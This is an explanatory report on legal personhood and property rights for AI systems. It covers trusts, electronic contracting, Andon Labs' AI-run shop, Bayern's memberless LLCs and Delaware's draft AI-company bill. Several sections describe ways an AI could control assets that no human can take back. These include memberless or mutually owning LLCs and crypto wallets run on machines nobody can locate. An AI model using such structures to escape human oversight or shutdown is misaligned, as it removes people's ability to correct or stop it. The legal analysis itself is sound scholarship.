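# Legal personhood and property rights for AI systems, and AI stand-ins that hold property for a human

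## What it means to be a legal person and to own property

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties of its own. Every living human is a legal person, and so are companies, universities and states. Legal persons can own houses, sign contracts and go to court, which chairs and computer programs cannot do. AI systems now make trades, negotiate contracts and run accounts for people and companies, and lawyers and politicians have begun to argue over whether such systems should be able to own property themselves. A related question concerns AI stand-ins, which are systems that someone builds or instructs to act as a particular human would, with authority over that human's affairs.

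Suppose a wealthy woman, Helen, spends her last years training an AI system on her diaries, her messages and a record of every investment she has made. Her family cannot tell its decisions from hers. Helen dies and leaves a fortune for the system to manage. Who owns the money?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. In the other, a family spends decades consulting a "generative ghost", an AI modeled on its late matriarch, even to settle quarrels.

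Under present law, neither Helen nor the AI can be the owner. Helen cannot because a human being's legal personhood ends at death, although Kurki notes in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that there is some dispute over whether every right ends with it. The AI cannot because it is an object, and an object cannot own anything. Finding the owner requires distinguishing four things that usually go together: being a legal person, holding property, benefiting from it and deciding what happens to it.

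### Natural and juristic persons

A natural person is a human being considered as a holder of legal rights and duties. A juristic person is a non-human legal person that the law creates, such as a company; some writers prefer "artificial", "juridical" or "fictional" person. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) say that the law recognises natural persons, who exist whether or not any statute mentions them, but brings juristic persons into existence. A court can dissolve a company, or disregard its separate existence and pursue the people behind it, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Modern human rights law, however, forbids states to strip any human being of legal personhood.

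On the traditional view, which Kurki sets out in several versions, having any legal right or any legal duty is enough to be a legal person. A stricter version requires both. The difference mattered in 2014, when a New York appeals court declined to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Newborn babies are legal persons even though they cannot bear legal duties either.

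Kurki's own theory treats legal personhood as a bundle of many entitlements and burdens. A legal person has a large share of them, but no single one is essential. A woman who could own property and sign contracts, but whom anyone could beat or kill without consequence, would have some important legal capacities, yet it would be strange to call her a legal person. Some items in the bundle are passive, meaning that a baby can have them: protection of life and body, the capacity to own property, freedom from being owned, and legal standing, which here means the ability to bring or defend a case in one's own name. Others are active, such as making one's own contracts and answering for one's own wrongs. Kurki concedes that this theory blurs the line between persons and non-persons.

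Alexander and colleagues distrust halfway statuses. Their main cautionary example is American slavery, under which slaveholders could sell a person as a thing while courts tried the same person as a criminal. They argue that legislators will have to classify each AI system as an object, a fictional person or a non-fictional person, with no upgrade from the second to the third. This conflicts only partly with the bundle theory, because they accept that a legislature may give a fictional person whatever rights suit public policy, and ownership could be one of them. A law that let AI systems own property would therefore imply nothing about their dignity or their right to exist.

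### A company, a river and a child

Three legal persons that nobody would confuse with one another show how far the bundle comes apart.

| | Company | Whanganui River | Young child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns property | Yes | Yes: parts of its bed, not its water | Yes, but someone else manages it |
| Makes contracts | Yes, through its officers | Through its human office | Through a representative |
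| Sues and defends cases | Yes | Through its human office | Through a representative |
| Pays tax | Yes | As one taxpayer with that office | Yes, though the representative sees to it |
| Speaks | With constitutional protection in the United States | Through its human office | Yes |
| Votes | No | No | Not until adulthood |

Kurki gives the example of Mary, a vet who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to hold her practice. She can then sign contracts and own property through either of two "legal masks", her own or the company's. If the practice fails, its creditors can take what Mary Inc. owns but ordinarily not Mary's home. A rule that stops an entity's creditors from taking its owner's assets is called a liability shield.

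Companies' share of the bundle of rights has also grown over time. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes AI personhood, contrasts the "thick" personhood of citizens with the "thin" personhood of companies, which excludes free speech and the vote. American companies cannot vote, but they now have free speech rights. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett 2026), also critical of AI personhood, traces the change from early business corporations, which had only the powers in their charters, to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which protected corporate political speech. Judges made this change case by case, so a legislature that gave AI systems thin personhood could not be sure that it would stay thin.

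New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* was the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person, according to *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019). The Whanganui River, legally named Te Awa Tupua, has all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person, and an office called Te Pou Tupua must exercise them. Two people hold the office, one nominated by the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river and the other by the Crown. The river owns the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, but the Act did not change rights in the water or existing private property.

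Kurki, in *Can Nature Hold Rights?*, considers it a legal fiction to call the river a person. Alexander and colleagues say the legal person is an organisation of humans whose rights and duties concern the river. On either reading, two identifiable people make the decisions, so the river is a poor precedent for an AI that would decide alone.

A two-year-old can own a house. In many common-law countries, such as England, a trustee holds it for the child. In many civil-law countries, the child owns it outright but has no power to manage it. The guardian handles any property tax. Children gain legal powers gradually, and Kurki uses Finland's law on religious freedom to show how small the steps can be. Custodians decide a small child's religious affiliation. From the age of twelve, the child must agree in writing to any change. From fifteen, the child may initiate a change with the custodians'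 written consent, and an adult decides alone.

Kurki applies the same thinking to AI systems on three scales: how separate a system's assets and obligations are from anyone else's, how freely it can act without someone cancelling what it does, and how far it, rather than someone else, bears the blame. A legislature could set each scale separately, for instance by giving an AI its own fund to pay for damage while letting a human veto any of its contracts.

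### Fictional persons and excluded people

Non-human legal persons date back to antiquity and mostly came about for convenience. Roman cities owned property in their own name. Medieval monks could not own anything, so their monasteries owned property instead. Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies fictional persons, *personae fictae*, that could hold assets but could not be excommunicated. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, could own, contract and sue as a single entity, though historians still disagree about whether its shareholders had limited liability. Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* finds that new legal persons of this sort arose more often from practical needs of government than from any belief in their moral agency. Over the same centuries, courts and legislatures denied some human beings much of the bundle of rights. The US Supreme Court held in *Dred Scott* in 1857 that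 the Constitution did not extend citizenship to people of black African descent. In England, a wife's movable goods became her husband's when they married. New York let married women own property from 1848, and the Netherlands, according to Brakel, only from 1956.

Some campaigners place AI systems next in this line, and one group compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that kept women from voting. The history supports part of the argument. Legislators and judges decide who counts as a legal person, they have got it terribly wrong, and long custom is a weak defence of any exclusion. But it does not follow that AI systems suffer the same wrong. Enslaved people and married women could suffer, choose and object long before the law treated them as full legal persons, and everyone who dealt with them could see this. Whether any AI system is conscious, or matters morally for some other reason,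 is still disputed. Partly for this reason, Chesterman (2026) calls the analogy "powerful but perilous" in *From Slaves to Synths?*. Companies are a safer comparison for a debate about property, because nobody had to show that they could suffer before they were allowed to own it.

### What an owner has

Owning a house is a relation to other people at least as much as to a building. While Helen is alive and owns a house, she has claims against everyone else, who must stay out unless she lets them in. She has powers to change other people's legal position by selling the house, renting it out, mortgaging it or leaving it to someone in her will. She has immunities, so her neighbour cannot sell the house without her consent. She also has liberties, which are weaker than claims. In Kurki's example, a woman may look at her neighbour's garden from her window, but the neighbour owes her no view and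 may put up a tall fence.

These distinctions go back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. They matter because ownership, like personhood, is made up of parts that can be held separately. Leibo and colleagues take their model from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work on shared resources showed, for example, that a person may have the right to use land without the right to sell it. When different people hold these rights, each can be partly correct in claiming to own the land.

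Whether an AI could hold an owner's claims, if a legislature wanted it to, depends on what a claim is, and philosophers of law disagree about that. On the will theory, Ali has a claim to a debt because he can demand payment or waive it. On the interest theory, he has it because being paid is good for him. An AI that can decide whether to enforce a debt could plausibly hold the claim on the first theory. The second requires a holder whose life can go well or badly, and it is much less clear that an AI qualifies. In an earlier chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki suggests that an AI that does not matter for its own sake might still, under certain conditions, hold claims as the "administrator" of a project that humans have defined. Helen's system fits that description fairly well, since the project is hers.

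### One house, four roles

At first, Helen's name is on the land register, so she has legal title, which is ownership as the law records it. She also collects the rent and enjoys the garden, so she is the beneficial owner, meaning the person who enjoys or ultimately controls property, whoever holds the title.

Helen then hires Omar to find tenants. Omar is her agent, which means he has authority to act for her and legally bind her. When Omar signs a lease on her behalf, Helen is the landlord. Omar earns a fee and owns no part of the house. Helen can dismiss him when she likes, and his authority usually ends when she dies.

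Later Helen transfers the house to Ruth, on trust for her grandson Leo. In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and must manage it for someone else or for a purpose. Ruth's name replaces Helen's on the register, and Ruth can sell the house if the terms of the trust permit, but she must use the proceeds for Leo's benefit. If she spends them on herself, Leo can sue. If she goes bankrupt, her own creditors cannot take the house. Ruth, unlike Omar, keeps her position when Helen dies, so a trust is more suitable than an agency for someone who wants their property managed according to their wishes after death.

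The beneficiary of a trust does not have to be a legal person. Some American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, and Kurki thinks one could argue that these pets already own property.

### Where AI systems stand now

Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a system that acts towards a goal without routine human direction. Meeting that definition does not make a system an agent in Omar's sense. When software makes a purchase, American statutes on electronic transactions validate the contract without making the software a legal person. Chesterman compares an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer.

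Courts and agencies elsewhere take the same approach. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law in 2025 and found that every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter treated AI systems as objects. Litigation over self-driving cars focuses on the liability of the driver, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain. The US patent office rejects applications that list an AI as the inventor. In June 2026, Brakel described the same position, that AI systems are tools and the companies that create them are responsible for the harm. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

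The supposed exceptions are weak. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, but Kurki found no legal consequences and attributed the announcement to marketing. Virginia's traffic code gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", but it also gives rights to electric bicycles. Kurki reads such clauses as shorthand for applying existing traffic rules, and points out that a driver who crushed a delivery robot would presumably compensate its owner. Proposals in Delaware and Argentina in 2026 are more serious because they concern companies that an AI would run.

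Roman slavery is a precedent for controlling property without owning it. A slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund called the *peculium*.

Helen's fortune belongs to whoever took title to it, which is a trustee if she set up a trust or a company if she moved the money into one. If her will left everything "to the AI", the gift would ordinarily fail and the money would pass to whoever came next under the will or the rules of inheritance. The AI may still pick every investment. But if Ruth is the trustee, she is the registered owner and the one Leo can sue, even if she buys and sells exactly as the AI recommends.

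## How an AI can control property today without owning it

An AI system can already spend money, run a shop and move assets that nobody else can move, even though it cannot own a house or a bank balance. It does this by making contracts on a user's behalf, making the decisions for a company that owns the assets, or using the private keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

### Software that contracts for its user

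Suppose Helen, while still alive, tells her AI system to keep her rental house in good repair. The boiler fails, the system orders a new one from a supplier's website, and the supplier's software accepts the order. Even though no human has read the order or the acceptance, Helen has a contract with the supplier, so she owes the price and the boiler will be hers.

In the United States, this result follows from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without an individual's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the words of the West Virginia Code's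 *Automated transaction* section.

The commissioners explain in their official comments that a program is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies, trusts and other legal or commercial entities, but not programs. In 1999, however, the drafters wrote that developments in AI might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

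Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, the use of an electronic agent does not invalidate a contract as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. An AI that acts for nobody therefore cannot use this rule to bind itself.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), drafted by the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, lets the parties agree on how to attribute what a system does. Without such an agreement, if Helen's system orders forty boilers, the order counts as hers because she used the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. Countries may also adopt an optional article, under which the supplier may not rely on the order if Helen could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. Forty boilers for one house would probably meet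 this test, but two might not.

The American model statute more narrowly protects a human who makes an error while dealing with someone else's software and gets no chance to correct it. It leaves most other errors to the ordinary law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that these rules already apply to AI shopping agents, and that the companies offering these agents manage the remaining risk through contract terms, error-prevention features and logs of what the agent did.

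Helen can stop her system by withdrawing its authority. The company that supplies the AI can switch it off, and her bank can refuse a payment. A shop's power to keep the system out is in dispute. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon for its users. The court found that the agent may have broken federal hacking law, because a customer's permission did not override Amazon's refusal. By August an appeals court had sent the case back to the lower court. Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), thinks the appeals ruling makes hacking claims harder to sustain when an agent works through the customer's own account and device. Shops can still try to enforce their terms of service.

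### A company with an AI in charge

Contracting for a user works only while there is a user. A company can outlast any particular human, and it can own things itself.

Andon Labs, a startup, opened a small shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, deals with vendors and handles hiring, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It also botched the staff schedule and placed large orders the shop did not need. Luna was still making the shop's decisions in November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

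The AI Luna does not legally own Andon Market, although the shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and signs a quotation from Luna with the title "Owner". Andon Labs signed the lease, as Blooloop's *Andon Market* reported, and Fortune (2026) found that the two full-time workers Luna hired are formally Andon Labs' employees. If the rent or the wages went unpaid, the landlord and the staff would sue Andon Labs. Andon Labs can also overrule Luna or shut the experiment down.

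A company wrapper is an ordinary company or similar entity that holds assets while an AI system makes the decisions. Nothing about it is legally new, but it is harder to say whether the humans behind it can leave.

### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that they can. The argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

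1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever an AI system determines.
3. The founder transfers the AI's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws.

The company now has no members. It can own a house, sign contracts and go to court, and the AI decides when it does. The company is liable for its own debts, up to the value of what it owns. Outsiders can still sue it, regulators can restrict it, and the state can bring an action to dissolve it, but no human inside the company can overrule the AI.

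Almost all the controversy is about the last step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for many state laws, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern reads the ninety days as a default rule too, which applies only if the operating agreement does not replace it. The official comment on the model act supports this reading, since it treats only dissolution by a court or by the state as mandatory. On Bayern's view, the founder can write an agreement that lets the company continue indefinitely without members.

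Matthew Scherer has been the main critic. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company with no members would no longer be one. Scherer also expected courts to reject the result as absurd, because legislatures wrote these statutes for businesses with humans behind them.

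Bayern has a good answer to the first point. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for periods when an LLC has no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Lawyers use such provisions to create "shelf" companies for later sale. But a shelf company is supposed to get members eventually, and Bayern concedes that it differs from an LLC that does business under an algorithm's control. A court could accept that the ninety-day limit can be extended but still refuse to let an LLC go without members permanently.

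Bayern responds to the charge of absurdity by asking how the dispute would reach a judge. In one example, a robot directs its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours learn that a robot controls the company and sue. Bayern asks what legal wrong they have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money. The example makes it plausible that courts would leave completed deals alone. It is weaker evidence that the company would survive, because a judge could respect the purchase and still order the company to wind up. Winding up can take years, though, and the company can sue and sell assets in the meantime.

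### Keeping members who cannot interfere

Bayern also describes ways to avoid leaving an LLC without a member. In one, a founder sets up two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so the rule about memberless companies does not apply. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) calls Bayern's reading of the memberless statutes "questionable" but accepts that the paired version would work. Corporate law has long restricted a similar arrangement. Delaware, for instance, bars a corporation from voting its own shares when it holds them through a company it controls, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

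Human members can also stay on without having any real power. In one version Bayern describes, a founder pays a thousand strangers a small sum to become members, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays twenty of them to always vote no, which is enough to block any change. An agreement among four friends that requires unanimity would work nearly as well. Either arrangement is much more secure than a company with one passive human member, who by default could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money. A deadlocked member could ask a court to dissolve the company, but judges seldom agree.

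LoPucki suggests several reasons someone might give up a company in this way. A donor might trust an algorithm to follow instructions that a charity would ignore, and someone else might want to fund terrorism. Founders might also hope to escape blame. If a founder tells the software to maximise returns and it later arranges a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime, leaving them with a lesser charge such as recklessness. Founders' protection from liability varies by country. German law, for example, makes shareholders liable for damage to the company if they knowingly, or through gross negligence, leave its management to someone who may not serve as a director.

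Regulators would have trouble detecting the technique. Operating agreements are private, and LoPucki wrote in 2018 that most American states sold companies without learning who controlled them. A founder could also name a false member. American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a founder could avoid one state's ban by forming the company in another state that allows the technique.

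The memberless company depends on a defensible but unproven reading of the statutes, so its legal basis is weaker than that of the versions with powerless members. For most purposes the difference hardly matters, because both leave an AI in charge of a company's property with no human who can easily take it back.

### Wrapping AI in legal form

Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought this argument to a much wider audience in 2023 with an essay in *Science*, "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law". They used "interspecific" to describe a legal system whose subjects include non-human entities that humans do not direct. They treated the zero-member LLC as possible under existing law, and they doubted that anyone would halt AI development. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* quotes their case for putting AI agents inside legal entities "that must obey human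 law". They argued that society would otherwise lose much of its ability to track what AI agents do and prevent harm. They also wanted developers to train AI systems on both the letter and the spirit of the law, with language models monitoring and rewarding compliance.

LoPucki started from the same legal premise but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, fearing that a company would help an AI hide. Software without a company can do damage but has trouble taking part in legitimate business. A company gives it a respectable identity, with employees who can attend meetings and open bank accounts.

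Whether a wrapper exposes an AI or conceals it depends on what the company must disclose. As long as the operating agreement is private and the register does not show who makes the decisions, LoPucki's argument is stronger. Gervais and Nay's argument depends on rules that existing LLC statutes lack, such as activity logs and a duty to tell trading partners that they are dealing with an AI. Nay now seems to accept this, since *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) includes both requirements in its outline of Delaware's draft bill.

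### Companies governed by blockchain

Some states have changed their company law to accommodate software. Under Vermont law, one type of LLC "may provide for its governance, in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and it can store programs that run automatically when certain conditions are met. Wyoming's 2021 law let a company describe itself as "algorithmically managed", but only if its code could be updated. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, counts several states that have adapted their law to businesses that run entirely on code.

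These laws make Scherer's charge of absurdity harder to defend, because legislators have now deliberately let code do work that managers used to do. They are weaker evidence that legislators would accept an AI in charge. The typical blockchain company uses code to count its members' votes and carry out the result, under rules that everyone can read in advance, whereas an AI agent makes judgements that even its developers may not be able to predict. Quinn notes that the Delaware draft is unusual in specifically allowing AI agents to be managers.

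### Holding the keys

Cryptocurrency lets an AI control assets without a user's account or a company. Each wallet has a private key, a very long secret number. To move coins, someone uses the key to sign an instruction, and the network checks that the signature matches the wallet but not who signed. A program that has the key and an internet connection can spend the coins as easily as a human could.

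Giving an AI the key to property does not give it legal title. Suppose Helen gave her AI system the only copy of the key to her bitcoin and then died. Her executor would have title to the coins but could not move them. The AI could send them anywhere in the world within the hour, though it would have no right to do so. If it sent them to a stranger, the executor might have a claim against the stranger, if the stranger could be identified. The executor might also have a claim against whoever ran the system, but could not sue the AI.

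Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by Andy Ayrey in New Zealand, is the most famous example of an AI with a crypto fortune. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024. Admirers later sent it tokens worth more than a million dollars on paper, and the press called it the first AI millionaire. But Ayrey kept control of the wallet, so he decided whether any payment went out. Legally, Truth Terminal was closer to Luna than to an independent owner.

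Humans have several ways to stop an AI that has its own keys. Whoever runs its computers can turn them off, though the coins are then lost unless someone has a copy of the key. An owner can set up the wallet so that each payment also needs a human's signature. Exchanges can refuse to turn the coins into ordinary money, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them. These measures help little if the AI has bitcoin, which has no issuer, and runs on machines that nobody can locate.

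An AI that controls money is also limited in what it can do with it. LoPucki imagines a program that extorts a ransom in bitcoin. It could receive the payment, but on its own it could not lease a building, open a bank account, sue anyone or order goods from Amazon. Shopping agents can now order goods through a human's account, but for the other tasks the program would still need a human or a company to act for it. Such a program might still buy a lot without owning any land. In Bayern's earlier example of a vending-machine business, it could pay people in bitcoin to install and restock the machines once it had verified their work.

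### What legal ownership would add

If a supplier takes Andon Market's money and delivers nothing, Luna cannot sue, but Andon Labs can if it thinks the case is worth the trouble. An AI with its own property and legal standing could sue without having to persuade anyone else to. Bayern's memberless company already comes close to this, if its software can hire a lawyer. If the company ignores a lawsuit against it, the other side can win by default. An AI that only holds the keys to a wallet would have no claim against a thief who copied them.

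Legal ownership by the AI would also protect the assets from the people who hold them now and from those people's creditors. Andon Labs' creditors can pursue whatever Andon Labs owns in the shop, and Andon Labs itself can take back the money it gave Luna. A memberless company keeps its property separate from its founder's debts, but the founder's third step made the AI's hardware and software company property, so a creditor who won a judgment against the company might end up owning the AI. To prevent that, the AI would need a right not to be owned as well as a right to own. Coins in a hidden wallet are already hard to seize, and making the AI their legal owner could leave them less protected, because creditors would then have someone to sue.

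The gain would be largest when the human leaves. Helen's system loses its authority to contract for her when she dies, and Luna's shop depends on Andon Labs staying in business. A wallet still works after its owner dies, but the coins belong to the owner's heirs, and the AI needs someone to pay for its servers. Bayern designed the memberless company to continue after its founder leaves. But if a court rejects Bayern's reading of the ninety-day rule, the company dissolves and someone has to wind it up, which could mean selling the AI along with everything else.

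## Companies managed by an AI: the Delaware and Argentine bills

Bayern had to fit AI-run companies into statutes that legislators wrote with humans in mind. Delaware and Argentina are now considering laws that would explicitly allow them. On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had introduced Delaware's draft in the legislature. Lawmakers will probably take it up in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress in late May, and it had not become law by the start of October.

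The Delaware draft grew out of a resolution of the state legislature. In response, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission set up a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents in company management, according to its annual report (2025). In such a sandbox, a government relaxes some rules for participating firms during a supervised trial. Spotlight Delaware reported that the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington. If legislators pass the draft of 2 June, it will become the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Because it would impose a tax and fees, three-fifths of the members of each house must vote for it to pass.

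### How an Artificial Intelligence Company would work

The draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC is a legal person separate from its owner, so it can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It has exactly one owner, called the member. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the member chooses. If the company is left without an AI manager, the member has thirty days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime.

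The AI manager would legally be the company's agent, as Omar was Helen's when he signed leases for her. This is new, because the statutes on electronic transactions treat software as a tool. The draft would instead give the AI an office with authority to bind the company and even to decide to pay out profits to the member. The draft's definition of a "person" includes an AI agent where the word refers to the manager. Like Virginia's clause about delivery robots, this is mostly shorthand, and it gives the AI neither property nor standing.

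The AI would own nothing, because the AIC has title to the assets. The AI also could not sue. Section 81-702 allows only the member to bring a case in the company's name to enforce the company's rights. Under the June text, if a customer refuses to pay, the AI can send reminders, but the member decides whether to sue. Some public descriptions of the proposal are wrong about this. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, announced the plan in July and wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file lawsuits.

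The member also has other powers over the AI. The operating agreement binds the AI, but only the company and the member can enforce it. The member can read all the company's records, and can retrain or alter the AI without amending the agreement as long as the agreement's summary of the AI stays accurate. By default, the member can also dissolve the company at any time.

Bayern's last step, in which the founder withdraws and leaves the AI in charge, would not work with an AIC. An AIC dissolves if it has no member, including when its member dies, and the operating agreement cannot change that. One AIC cannot own another, so a founder could not set up a pair that own each other. However, a Delaware LLC may be the member. If Bayern is right that an LLC can continue without members, a memberless LLC could own an AIC, and neither company would have a human owner. This is a remote risk during the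 trial, since each applicant has to name a human contact and officials can reject the application. The risk would matter more if the AIC moved out of the sandbox and into the state's general law, which Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants if the trial goes well.

LoPucki worried that founders would escape blame because nobody could prove that they intended what their software did. The draft addresses part of this problem by presuming that the AI and the AIC know whatever the AI can derive from its training, and that the AI intends its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Someone who sues an AIC for fraud would therefore have much less to prove about what went on inside the model. But the presumptions don't cover the company's member, so holding the member liable would still require evidence of what the member did and knew, or should have known.

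### The supervised trial

An applicant would have to be admitted to the trial before forming an AIC. A committee with ten voting members would decide on applications: the Secretary of State, who chairs it, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, the chair of the AI Commission, and six people appointed by the Governor and the Secretary of State. An applicant would have to describe the risks to trading partners and the public, plan how to wind down the test, and swear that it has the technical ability to shut off its AI. It could ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but the agency that administers a law could veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection laws would apply regardless. The committee would normally have thirty days to decide, and nobody could appeal its decision.

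Only entities organised under Delaware law may apply, so Helen could not put her rental house into an AIC directly. She would have to form a Delaware entity, such as an LLC, to own the AIC. Participants may test their AI only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let Helen's AIC rent the house to a company but not to a family.

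Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must identify its owner, give the trial's expected end date, and say where to send complaints. It must also disclose that the state does not endorse it and that a liability shield applies. The required disclosures do not include an explicit statement that an AI is in charge, but the company's name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase, and its public certificate must state that an AI manages it. A counterparty that goes ahead after receiving the disclosures accepts that any dispute will go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury.

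Officials would learn much more than the public would. A participant must keep its business records about the test, including the AI's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after it leaves the trial, and hand them over when the state asks. The draft exempts these submissions from public-records law. Outsiders could find out who owns an AIC and what it is for, and read the committee's final report. If an AI did something alarming and nobody sued, the public might never find out why. The draft still addresses LoPucki's fear of hidden AI-run companies better than existing LLC law does.

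The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, an unfair practice, activity outside the company's stated purpose or harm to Delaware's residents. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the programme up to 30 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

### Who pays when the loss exceeds the capital

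An AIC has the same basic liability shield as any LLC. Section 81-303 also protects the member from being held liable solely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agent, if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the AI acted.

The member is still liable if they use the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. A violation counts as wilful even if the member did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member is also liable if they let the AIC do business they knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

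To be adequately capitalised under section 81-102, an AIC must be able to keep operating, pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its kind of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash assets.

In an example with invented figures, Harbour Tech, a Delaware LLC, gets into the trial and forms Harbour AIC, which runs freezers for seafood wholesalers. The minimum amount is $100,000. Harbour AIC has $250,000 in cash, $50,000 worth of equipment and $100,000 of debts, so its assets exceed the $200,000 it needs. The AI then switches off a warehouse's freezers to save electricity, and a wholesaler loses $900,000 worth of fish. Harbour AIC now owes $1 million and has $300,000 in assets.

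If the shield holds, the creditors share what the company has. Before winding-up costs, and assuming they all rank equally, each gets thirty cents on the dollar. The wholesaler receives $270,000 and loses $630,000. Harbour Tech loses only the $200,000 it had in the AIC.

The wholesaler's lawyer would also rely on section 81-402, which requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. To be adequately capitalized after the accident, Harbour AIC would need assets of more than the $1 million it owes plus the $100,000 minimum, or $1.1 million. Harbour Tech would have to pay in just over $800,000, and every creditor would then be paid in full.

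Harbour Tech would reply that section 81-303 protects it from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and that the same section measures capital at the time of the AI's act, when Harbour AIC had plenty. Both arguments have support in the text. The wholesaler's reading leaves the member with hardly any protection, but on Harbour Tech's reading it is hard to see why the drafters gave creditors the power to enforce contributions. A court might compromise by requiring the member to replace money that the business loses in ordinary trading but not money it loses in a disaster, though the draft has no wording that makes this distinction.

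| What the court decides | Wholesaler receives | Harbour Tech pays in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Capital was adequate, and no top-up is due | $270,000 | Nothing |
| Capital was adequate, but creditors can enforce a top-up | $900,000 | Just over $800,000 |
| Capital was too low for the business, and the AIC was Harbour Tech's instrument or agent | Up to $900,000 | The wholesaler's shortfall |
| Harbour Tech should have known that freezer work was outside the AIC's stated purpose | Up to $900,000 | The wholesaler's shortfall |
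| Harbour Tech was itself careless, for instance in testing the AI | Up to $900,000 | Whatever ordinary negligence law requires |

Low capital removes a defence but does not automatically make the member liable. The wholesaler would still have to persuade the court that Harbour AIC was Harbour Tech's instrument or agent. This might nevertheless be the wholesaler's best route, since a judge could easily conclude that $200,000 of net assets was too little for a business that looks after $900,000 worth of someone else's fish.

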